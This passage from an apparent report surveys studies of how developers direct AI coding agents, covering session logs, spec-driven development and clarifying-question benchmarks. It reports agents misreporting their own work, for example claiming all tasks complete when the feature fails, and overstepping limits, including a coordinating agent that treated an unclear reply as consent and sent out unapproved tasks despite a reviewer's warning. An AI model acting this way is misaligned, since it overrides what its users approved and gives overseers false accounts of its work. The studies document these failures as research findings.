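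An agent can't bear liability either. A fixed price moves risk to a contractor because the contractor has money to lose. Ye and Tan note that language-model agents typically exist for only one task, which leaves nobody to punish once it ends, so their system stops an agent that breaks its limits. If the charity's agent sends the trustees the anonymous donors' names, the charity has to deal with the consequences, even if it recovers money from the agent's provider.

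The speed of agents also changes which formalities are worthwhile. At $48 an hour, the five minutes the manager spends reading and approving the change order cost $4. That is twice the cost of the agent's work on the change, but it is worthwhile if it removes a 10% chance of $120 in rework. Written approval would not be worthwhile for a change as small as a new heading colour.

For most small changes that are easy to undo, the agent can follow the contractor's duty to proceed. It makes the change immediately, adds it to a list of changes, and shows her the list at the next checkpoint. Written approval makes more sense before an irreversible action or a change that would undo much of the finished work. The thank-you emails can't be unsent, and they are also a new job outside the scope of the reports. They need their own statement of work, which should say that the anonymity rule and the April-to-March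 year still apply.

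## Logs of real sessions: how people direct coding agents

A developer who wants a coding agent to do something different usually types another message. Some coding tools save these messages, and researchers have gathered tens of thousands of sessions that developers made public. These developers were doing their own work, so no experimenter had decided in advance what they wanted. But the logs mostly contain what people typed, so they omit opinions about a draft that people kept to themselves.

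### Where the logs come from

Most of the public logs came from two tools. SpecStory saves a developer's chats with an AI assistant as files inside the project. Entire.io records sessions with agents that run in a terminal and links each session to the code it produced. Users of both tools published the logs with their projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used SpecStory logs to study Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a growing collection of session logs from Entire.io. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined SpecStory logs with an early part of SWE-chat to study how sessions go wrong, so its results are not independent of the other two studies.

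| Study | Sessions | Who is in it | How messages were labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, editor study | 11,579, from September 2024 to March 2026 | 899 developers. Two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor. | A language model gave each message one or more of 20 purposes. |
| Baumann and colleagues, September 2026 version | Almost 18,000, from January to September 2026 | 589 users. About 69% of sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 16% came from Entire.io's own project. | A language model marked each message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. |
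| Tang and colleagues, breakdown study | 20,574, from September 2024 to April 2026 | Developers on 1,639 projects | A language model picked out episodes in which the developer objected. A second pass discarded 46% of them for lack of evidence. |

The users in these logs are early adopters with public projects, many of them hobby projects, and the labels are rough. The model that marked pushback in SWE-chat matched the human label on 67 of 100 test messages, or 79 when the only choice was between pushback and everything else. In the breakdown study, 93% of sampled episodes were genuine, but the model labeled the cause correctly only 72% of the time.

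Anthropic has also studied Claude Code sessions from its own records, which include private projects. To protect privacy, its researchers had Claude classify the sessions and did not read them.

### Requests refined step by step

In the editor study, developers asked for something new in 5.86% of messages and for changes to existing or unfinished code in 24.84%. In another 7.21%, they redirected the assistant when its code ran but was not what they meant. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers refine their requests as they go instead of specifying the whole task upfront.

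The shares alone are weak evidence for this. Sessions averaged 6.5 messages, so requests for something new would have made up only about 15% of messages even if every session had opened with a complete specification of something new and nobody had asked for anything new afterward.

Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters versus 499) and more often gave background information or set limits on what the assistant could do. But only 15.89% of them asked for something new. Many sessions continued work from an earlier session, so the first message in a log is often not the start of the work. The original request may be in another chat, or in one of the planning documents that developers had the assistant write.

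The refinements also had different causes. Sometimes the assistant had misunderstood, sometimes the developer's goal had changed, and sometimes the code needed updating because another part of the system had changed. The label for adjustments covers all of these. If the charity's manager asked the agent to group gifts by project and then to leave anonymous donors off the trustees' list, both messages would get that label, although the first requirement is emergent and the second is late-disclosed. A request for a second step that she had planned from the start would also get the label.

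In a minority of sessions, developers gave most of their instructions at the start. Tang and colleagues grouped the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages by the order in which different kinds of message appeared. In one group of 460 sessions (9.46%), the developer typically opened with a substantial instruction, often with limits on the assistant's behaviour, and then mostly sent messages like "continue". The 9.46% figure doesn't measure how many developers can write a full request. It leaves out 6,715 shorter sessions, in some of which a good first request may have finished the job. The groups also overlap a lot, and a substantial instruction may still leave out something important.

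### Pushback and changes of mind

A turn is one message from the user and the work the agent does in response. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in 45.7%.

The second figure includes messages that don't change a requirement and leaves out some that do. Baumann and colleagues told their model to count a message as a correction if the user cleared up a misunderstanding, supplied missing context or changed the requirements. "I said X not Y" and "on second thought, skip the tests" are both corrections, but only the second changes a requirement. Bug reports also count as pushback. A request to make a button blue counts as ordinary progress, even if the user had asked for green an hour earlier.

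Pushback was most common, at 74%, in building the parts of a program that people see and in fixing records in version control, the system that tracks changes to code. The first result fits the idea that requesters recognise what they want when they see it on the screen. But taste hardly matters in fixing version control records, so agents may simply be bad at both kinds of work.

SWE-chat has a separate label, "mind changers", for sessions in which the user changes direction. It applied to 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the rest. The label is meant for people who revise what they are building, not how the agent builds it, so the charity's manager might not qualify, since she wanted donor reports throughout. The labelling model mislabelled 31 of 100 test sessions, which makes the estimates for such a small category unreliable.

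The most direct count of changed requirements comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
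| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% |

New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If 5% of interruptions in both groups were to change a requirement, that happened in roughly one turn in every 220 to 400. Requirements must have changed more often than that, because the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds and users could usually wait for the agent to finish before asking for a change. Some of the interruptions to supply "missing technical context" probably also added requirements that users hadn't stated earlier.

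Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The developers reported stepping in when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. These answers fit the agent errors in the logs, but people may remember an agent's mistakes better than their own changes of mind.

### How much of the code survives

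Baumann's group also compared the code agents wrote with the code developers committed (saved to the project's permanent history). In the September 2026 version, 59.4% of agent-written code was committed, compared with 44.3% in the April version.

Agents may have improved, but the collection also changed, growing from 205 projects to 707 while Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. We can't tell how much of the rise came from better agents without following the same developers on similar work.

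Developers chose not to commit most of the lost code. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 had left no trace in the commit, even in another form. It is unclear from the figures why developers dropped the code. The agent may have made an error, or the developer may have changed a requirement or asked for an experiment she never meant to keep. A deleted draft can still be useful. The charity's first report, which read like a bill, would count as lost code, but it led the manager to ask for the gifts by project.

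### What goes wrong, and who corrects it

The breakdown study offers the best chance to separate gaps in a request from agent error. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected, and sorted them into seven main forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes had more than one label.

| Form of breakdown | Share of episodes | Example from the logs |
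|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38.33% | The agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to. |
| Misreading intent | 26.95% | Asked for pagination, the agent builds an endlessly scrolling page, and the developer can't find the next page. |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | The agent reports ten of ten tasks complete, and the feature fails on first use. |
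| Faulty code | 17.82% | A new test expects the wrong year. |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | The agent blames old settings for errors that are in the current code. |
| Doing more than asked | 10.20% | Asked why a slide is in landscape format, the agent changes the format. |
| Faulty commands | 2.87% | The agent uses a command that the developer's terminal doesn't accept. |

The researchers traced 44.10% of the misread intents, or about 12% of all episodes, to an underspecified request. A fuller request or a question from the agent would have been most likely to help in these cases.

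The researchers attributed 73.68% of broken constraints to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction. More detail in the request would not obviously have prevented these failures, and it would have added instructions that the agent could break. In terminal sessions, where people tend to hand over larger jobs, broken constraints made up 49.49% of episodes, compared with 32.26% in editors. Underspecified requests caused a smaller share in terminals than in editors (11.15% against 17.65%). The two settings also differ in their agents and tasks, so job size may not explain these differences.

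Some of these "stated" constraints may have been stated late, or not at all. In one episode, a developer wanted help adding passwordless login, and the agent changed the settings in a way that destroyed existing user accounts. The study labels this as breaking a stated constraint, but describes the agent's error as failing to infer the constraint once the loss was visible. The developer had wanted to keep the accounts all along and probably never thought to mention it.

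The study has no label for developers who change their minds. The researchers briefly had one for inconsistent instructions, but it applied to only 0.11% of episodes and they merged it into underspecified requests. Changes of mind could still be common, because the study records no episode when the agent carries out a change correctly and the developer has nothing to object to. It does capture some mishandled changes. In 4.30% of cases, the cause was the agent losing track of earlier context, for example by reverting to an outdated interface design.

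Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible fix. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself unprompted. The last figure is weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study looked for episodes with an objection and would seldom include errors the agent noticed before the developer did.

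In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, but developers were often there to step in. An agent working overnight would not have that protection.

### Reviewing plans and redirecting a running agent

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn approvals off and can interrupt the agent at any time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

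Approving actions is a poor way to check requirements. The manager could let the agent open a spreadsheet and write nine hundred files without learning that the files cover the wrong year. People also don't always look closely at what they approve. Even among developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

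Reviewing a plan is closer to what a requester needs. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan was the agent's last action before 14.7% of interruptions, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. Baumann's group infers that users often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. The log may count rejecting a plan as an interruption, which would inflate the figure. Either way, people are objecting when changes take little work, as they did during the specification reviews at GDS.

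Among the visible fixes, developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, and Tang's group suggest that clicking an undo button takes less effort than describing a rollback. But restoring the files doesn't show the agent which requirement it got wrong. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), based on interviews with 12 experienced users, reports a gap between watching an agent and being able to control it. The users wanted finer ways to redirect its work.

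The agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In SWE-chat, however, interruptions were more common (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than questions (about 3%). The two studies cover different users, and SWE-chat seems to count only questions asked through a dedicated tool, which would miss questions in the agent's ordinary replies.

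### Work other than coding

There is far less evidence about other kinds of work. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The researchers saw individual actions rather than whole sessions, so they couldn't follow a requirement as it changed.

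Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that people increasingly use Claude Code for work other than coding. Across about 400,000 sessions, the share spent on analysing data or writing documents rose from about 10% in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. In sessions of all kinds, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent made the remaining 30% or so of the planning decisions, but the study doesn't establish how many of those the users noticed or would have made differently.

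### What the logs cannot show

Session logs show little of the code that developers reject without saying so. SpecStory doesn't consistently record clicks that accept or reject code, and a developer may fix a line by hand without comment. SWE-chat misses sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, because those logs never reach the public project. Baumann's group had a model rate each session's success, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

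The logs don't show wishes that users never state. If the charity's manager settles for the calendar year because she can't face another round of changes, her log will look like a satisfied customer's. The logs also can't reliably separate late-disclosed requirements from emergent ones, because the difference depends on how the user would have answered if someone had asked about them earlier.

Comparing users who make detailed requests with users who make vague ones can't reliably show how much a fuller first request helps. In Anthropic's study of expertise, sessions with novice users reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Users were rated partly on how precisely they framed directions, but the rating also depended on who corrected whom during the session, so a session that went badly could have lowered its user's rating.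 People who know a subject well also have other advantages, such as spotting mistakes sooner.

A better test would rerun the same session with a different agent or a different request. The recorded user can't reply in a changed session, so *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from 89 recorded sessions. Each has the original user's goals and the conditions that led the user to raise or drop them. For example, it objects to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

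The researchers replayed each session with two agents, one told to avoid whatever the real user had objected to and the other told to repeat it. The first agent scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, using a measure that combined success with how few messages the user had to send. Knowing the objections in advance therefore seems to help, though the instructions were based on hindsight, which a requester doesn't have at the start.

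The simulation is also only a rough copy of a person. Its individual replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, the best score among the simulators tested. Its requests are also limited to what the original user revealed, so a replay of the charity manager's session could not produce an idea that a different first draft would have given her.

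## Written specifications for coding agents in practice

A requirement typed into a chat is easily lost, because the next session may start without it and a colleague may never see it. Many developers now use what they call spec-driven development, in which the agent writes the requirements into a file stored with the code and starts building only when that file is ready. Engineers have long tried to write specifications first, but doing so now takes much less effort because an agent can draft one in minutes and work from ordinary language.

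### One tool, step by step

Spec Kit is a free set of templates and commands that works with many coding agents. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* gives these steps:

1. Constitution: write down the standing rules that later steps must respect.
2. Specify: describe the wanted result and anything that must stay as it is. This becomes a file called spec.md.
3. Clarify: settle any behaviour that is still uncertain.
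4. Plan: choose a technical design.
5. Tasks: break the plan into a list of jobs.
6. Analyze: check that the files agree with one another.
7. Implement: write the code.
8. Converge: look for remaining gaps. If this adds tasks, repeat steps 7 and 8.

The charity's anonymity rule would belong in the constitution, and the clarify step gives the agent a chance to ask about it. If the manager moves the reporting year before step 7, the agent can change one line of spec.md and redo the plan and the tasks. If she moves it after the tool is finished, the result depends on how the team treats old specifications. GitHub offers three choices:

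| Choice | What happens when the reporting year changes |
|---|---|
| Keep each finished specification as a historical record | The old file still gives the calendar year. A new file describes the change, and readers need to know which is newer. |
| Keep spec.md current | The agent corrects spec.md, then rewrites the plan and tasks to match. |
| Let discoveries flow back from the code, tasks or plan | The agent may change the code first, but must then bring all the files into line. |

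If the manager makes a change in chat and nobody copies it into spec.md, the converge step could detect that the code doesn't match the file and add a task to bring back the calendar year.

### Specification files in 73,000 repositories

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of how written specifications for coding agents are used in practice. In July 2026, the researchers searched GitHub for files named spec.md or specs.md and found 470,795 in 73,030 public repositories. About 92% of the files first appeared in 2026.

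These figures show that the practice is spreading fast, but fewer people have chosen it than the totals would imply. One account that generates apps automatically owns 13,749 of the repositories. Only 923 repositories have 100 or more stars, a rough sign of public interest. Some people also try a tool once and stop. Among repositories with at least ten stars that used a named tool, about 30% had at most one commit involving a specification.

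For closer study, Agarwal and colleagues kept 266 repositories that had at least ten stars, an open-source licence, a named tool and ten or more commits involving specifications. These held 36,890 files, 78.4% of which came from one tool, OpenSpec.

A language model then classified the contents of 1,000 of the files. Nearly all stated requirements, but an estimated 77.6% also described how to build the software, although OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to put that elsewhere. Interviewees said they added such detail when they doubted the agent's ability or when the agent could not know something, such as how an internal system worked. The added detail means more of the specification can go out of date. Three-quarters of the files that had it named things like functions, file paths or library versions. A programmer tidying the code can change these without affecting a requirement such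 as "The reports cover April to March".

An estimated 82% of the specifications described new features. Interviewees often skipped the specification process for small tasks, bugs and urgent fixes. That saves time, but a small fix can change what the software does and make the older specification wrong.

### Whether people keep specifications current

In the 266 repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. It would be easy to conclude that people write these files and forget them, but the figure mixes files with different purposes. OpenSpec stores them separately:

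| OpenSpec file | Purpose | Share with one recorded commit |
|---|---|---|
| Archived change | Record of a finished change | 95.4% |
| Open change | Description of a change in progress | 84.2% |
| Capability specification | What one part of the system should do now | 47.4% |

Nobody needs to edit an archived change, and archived changes outnumber capability specifications by about three to one. OpenSpec also moves files when it archives them, and Agarwal and colleagues' method lost the commits made before a move. Even for capability specifications, the number of commits is a poor test of whether a file is out of date, because a file with one commit may describe a feature that never changed. The researchers did not check whether the code's behaviour had changed while the file stayed the same, which would be needed to tell the two cases apart.

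Their interviews are better evidence that the problem exists. Most of the 21 practitioners reported that code and specification had diverged, in one of two ways. If a specification says a login expires after 30 minutes, an agent might set the limit to 60 by mistake, or the team might later decide on 60 and not update the specification. In both cases the code says 60 and the specification says 30, so an automatic check can report the mismatch but can't determine which one to correct.

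*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students in a university course who had a week to build an application with agents. If they changed direction, they had to write a new, dated specification that named the one it replaced. The students produced 277 specifications. They or their agents edited 12% of these after work on them had begun, and only one specification explicitly replaced another. The students may not have changed direction often in a week, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the rule. One team rewrote its project's history to make its specifications look older than they were, so a specification's date is weak evidence that a team planned before building.

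### What practitioners say they gain

Most interviewees told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made agents more reliable, with less rework or supervision, but they could not separate this from the improvement in the models over the same period. The interviewees were also volunteers, and eight of the 21 had built and released a tool of this kind. The researchers also analysed Reddit posts, which were more sceptical. One team that had used the method for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its runs with specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long.

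Specifications also helped some people find out what they wanted. One interviewee reads the agent's draft specification and asks, "is that what I want?" A specification can therefore reveal a requirement before any code exists, as the reviews at GDS seem to have done. But interviewees also kept developing their ideas while they built, much as the charity's manager needed to see a draft. Some who had only a vague idea made a prototype first.

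Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of writing a specification may come from the person thinking the job through, rather than from the agent having the file. If so, reading a plan carefully might work as well, which resembles Berry and Wing's point about thinking through a problem twice. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing this with three groups: people who write a specification and give it to the agent, people who write one but withhold it, and people who write none.

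This benefit also depends on someone reading the draft. Most interviewees who used tools but had not built one read specifications only in part or left the review mainly to other agents. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will pass despite it.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better specifications are linked to better results in 114 repositories. The researchers scored each repository's specifications, plans and task lists for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams may differ in many other ways. The researchers identified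 bug fixes from the wording of commit messages, which varies between teams. Results for bug density were mixed, and the researchers treat all these associations as hypotheses to test.

### A student course and an audited workflow

Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents*, taught the method to 14 third-year students in four teams at a Japanese university. Students in 2024 and 2025 tended to add more lines of code than those in 2022 and 2023. The teachers introduced spec-driven development only in 2025, however, and no weekly comparison found a significant difference between 2024 and 2025. The increase fits the spread of AI tools in general better than it fits the use of specifications. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. (Three of Pinto's teams reached a target of 100,000 lines by generating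 code that their applications never used.)

Every week, the Japanese teachers also asked each student to explain the code they had submitted. Students who used no AI to write code understood theirs well throughout. Understanding fell in three teams in a week when their use of AI was very high, but there was no clear statistical trend overall. These interviews probably pushed students to study their code, which makes any harm from relying on agents harder to see.

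*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) gives the closest view of what happens when someone changes a request partway through. In this workflow, the user approves a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list in turn. A coordinating agent then gives each task to another agent, along with a list of the files that agent may change. After each block of tasks, the coordinator compares the project folder with its earlier state and should stop if it finds a change not declared in any task.

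The study covers nine features in seven projects, including books and a research paper as well as software. The coordinator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in four. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage. In another three, the coordinator had changed files outside any task because the authors had requested or authorised the changes during the work, though the logs are inconsistent about one of these. The true number is higher, because the coordinator recorded some other undeclared changes as acceptable.

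The workflow had four approval stages but no procedure for changing the task list once work had started. In some projects the coordinating agent improvised one by adding numbered amendments, which the authors approved. In another, it asked whether to replace a chapter's figures, took an unclear reply as consent and added four tasks. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The coordinating agent edited them and sent them out within two minutes, and the authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

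A short change order would have settled what the reply meant before the work was done. Abdo and Brom suggest something similar, an approved amendment that later checks would take into account, but they haven't tested it. Their study can show how such a workflow fails, but it can't show how much the workflow helps, because they designed it, were its only users and had no comparison group. In addition, an AI agent analysed logs that the same kind of agent had written.

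### The dispute over specifications

Supporters say a specification preserves intent for the people and agents who work on the project later. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* describes specifications as "living, executable artifacts that evolve with the project". Critics object that spec-driven development repeats the faults of heavy up-front design, or that the specification soon stops matching the code. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) argues that developers update the code and put off updating the specification indefinitely. An agent that relies on the outdated specification can do a lot of damage, because it writes hundreds of lines a minute.

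The repository data address only part of the supporters' claim. They show that many people adopt the method and that the files outlast the chat, but not that anyone benefits. Agarwal and colleagues also found that most archived changes were agents' descriptions of what had changed, without the reasons. A later reader could learn that the charity's year runs from April to March, but not that this was to match the accounts, and might change it back. A few interviewees in organisations where product owners and other colleagues read the specifications did report better shared understanding.

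The comparison with heavy up-front design is only partly fair. Many practitioners revise specifications as they build, and the files are usually short, with a median of 527 words for an OpenSpec capability specification and 1,286 for one from Spec Kit. The complaint about overhead has more support, since most interviewees mentioned the tokens, time or mental effort that planning took. None of these studies can show whether less rework later makes up for that overhead. Finding out would require controlled tests in which agents do the same job with and without a full specification.

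The evidence on drift is stronger. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Xu and Wu with 320 runs of two coding agents. Without an extra instruction to correct for drift, the agents followed an outdated instruction file instead of the existing code in about 90% of their choices, so an outdated specification may be worse than none.

### Revising the specification at every change

A team can take a middle course between a fixed specification and none by revising the file each time a requirement changes. OpenSpec is built for this. The agent describes a proposed change in a separate file. When the work is finished, the tool merges the new requirements into the capability specification and archives the change file. This works much like a change order with an amended baseline, and it produces the two documents Parnas and Clements wanted: a clean description of the current design and a separate history.

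Keeping a specification up to date costs money. Suppose that after a change, it costs $1 for the agent to update the charity's specification and $4 for the manager to spend five minutes checking it. If an outdated line would cause $120 of rework, the update is worthwhile when there is more than about a 4% chance (5/120) that a later job will rely on that line. The charity will need donor reports every year, so the chance is probably much higher. For a one-off report, the manager can throw the specification away, as a few of Agarwal's interviewees did with theirs.

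These invented figures assume that the change affects one file. One interviewee warned that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". If the manager has to check ten files at $5 each, the threshold rises to about 42%, and she may reasonably skip the update. Leaving out implementation details means there is less to correct. An agent searching the project may also read a replaced requirement in the archive and follow it.

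Agarwal and colleagues suggest that tools draft the updates from the request and the changed code, and that a person confirm them. They also advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria themselves, even when agents write everything else. For example, the charity's manager could approve the test for gifts on 31 March and 1 April without reading any code.

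## Experiments on asking questions before work starts

The clarify step in a tool like Spec Kit helps only if the agent asks about the right things. Session logs aren't enough to tell whether it does, so experimenters take a task whose requirements they already know and hide some from the agent.

### How the experiments work

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used what is now the usual design. They started with 500 issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features in real software. Human reviewers had already confirmed that each contained enough information to work from. A language model then shortened the issues, removing details such as error messages and code. The agent received the short version and could question a simulated user that had the original. If the original didn't contain an answer, the simulated user said it didn't have that information. The researchers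 then ran the original issue's tests to check whether the agent's code worked.

To do well, an agent has to notice that something is missing, ask a question that the person can answer, and use the answer well. When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many short issues as full ones, while Llama 3.1 70B solved only 54% as many. Some of the remaining loss occurred because agents used the answers poorly. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, would ask which files to change, get the answer, and then search the code for them anyway.

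Agents of that period were also poor at drawing out users' preferences. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated travellers revealed their preferences gradually, and in the main test the best model uncovered only 26% of those preferences by asking.

### Noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues separately tested whether agents notice when details are missing. They randomly gave each agent either the full issue or the short one and let it decide whether to ask questions. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking.

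| Agent | Instruction | Asked about short issues | Asked about full issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | You may ask if anything is unclear | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asking is critical to success | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Asking is critical to success | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions about almost every issue and Qwen about none, so neither could tell the short issues from the others. Claude Sonnet 4 could, and when it was more strongly encouraged to ask, it asked more often when a question was needed and less often when one wasn't. The test was fairly easy, though, because the short issues were visibly vaguer, and an agent could react to that without knowing what was missing.

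An agent finds other gaps only after it starts exploring. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five "blockers" into each of 300 programming and database tasks. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory piece of information that the agent needs to finish correctly. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but the task never defines "quick".

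In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before opening any files will miss most gaps of this kind. The charity's agent couldn't have asked about unpaid promises until it had read the spreadsheet. An agent should read first, then ask, and only then build. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have done something similar in the Ambig-SWE experiment. It explored the code before asking and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen, with about four questions per issue instead of six.

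### Penalising needless questions

An agent could find every gap by asking hundreds of questions, but the requester would soon give up on it. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real blocker, and recall (R) is the share of the blockers that it asks about. Their score is

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of them has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. If it had found the same four with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

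In the first results, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. Much of this drop follows from the rule that an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers will find all four in only 14% of tries. Even if it makes no other mistakes, it will succeed at least once in three tries on about 36% of tasks.

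In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking as of December 2026, the best newer models, Muse Wonder 1.0 and Claude Fable 5.2, scored 79.67% and 77.33%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.33%. Opus had solved only about 24% of all tasks in the April paper, so the testing conditions may have changed. The ranking's scores appear to count solved tasks, so they don't show how many needless questions the models asked.

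Ask-F1 also gives every blocker equal weight. This is reasonable in HiL-Bench, where missing any one ruins the result, but in most jobs some gaps matter far more than others. For example, the charity's manager would rather be asked about anonymous donors than about the typeface.

### Which missing information matters

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to measure how much different kinds of information matter to a coding agent. They sorted the contents of software issues into six categories, including error information, expected behaviour and details of how to build the solution. A model rewrote each of 500 issues in three ways, leaving out different categories. An agent then attempted 700 of these versions without asking questions and solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

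Several categories could be missing at once, so the researchers divided the loss among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose the charity's tool crashes, and the manager's report could include the error message, a description of the correct output, or both. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the report contains | Chance that the agent fixes the problem |
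|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Error message only | 35% |
| Correct output only | 25% |
| Both | 50% |

If she adds the error message first, it raises the chance by 15 points, and the correct output then adds another 15. If she starts with the correct output, it adds 5 points and the error message adds 25. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

- Error message: (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points
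- Correct output: (15 + 5) / 2 = 10 points

Together they account for the whole 30-point gain.

The researchers didn't have a success rate for every combination, so they trained statistical models to predict success from the categories present and calculated Shapley values for the predictions. Error information had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by details of the solution (0.098). Expected behaviour had a smaller effect (0.057).

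This ranking is tentative. The margins of error overlap, and the figures average the sizes of the effects without their signs, so they show how strongly a category moved the predictions but not whether it helped. The paper also reports that the models were over 80% accurate, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But the agent failed 76% of the 700 tasks, so always guessing failure should have been right 76% of the time.

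Vijayvargiya's group then trained CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before a separate agent starts work. Its reward was the average of four scores. One penalised questions that the issue had already answered, and another penalised generic or repetitive questions. The third measured answerability, the share of questions whose answers were in the original issue. For example, a user can usually share an error trace but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. The fourth measured relevance, giving more credit for questions about categories with high Shapley values.

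The researchers tested it on 250 issues:

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved about as many issues as GPT-5 (three more) and asked 41% fewer questions. A requester could have answered only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, roughly the same share as for GPT-5.

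Without the answerability reward, CLARITI was hardly better than asking nothing. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That may be true, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model with a similar share (33.9%), still helped the agent solve 29.6% of the issues. Something else probably contributed to CLARITI's drop in performance.

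### When a correct answer makes the result worse

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested asking questions on 189 tasks that require a formal specification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could ask a maximum of either three or ten questions, and a simulated developer with access to the correct specification answered them. Sonnet then rewrote the task description in ordinary language, and a model translated it into Lean.

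| Model that wrote the Lean | Correct without questions | With up to 3 questions | With up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

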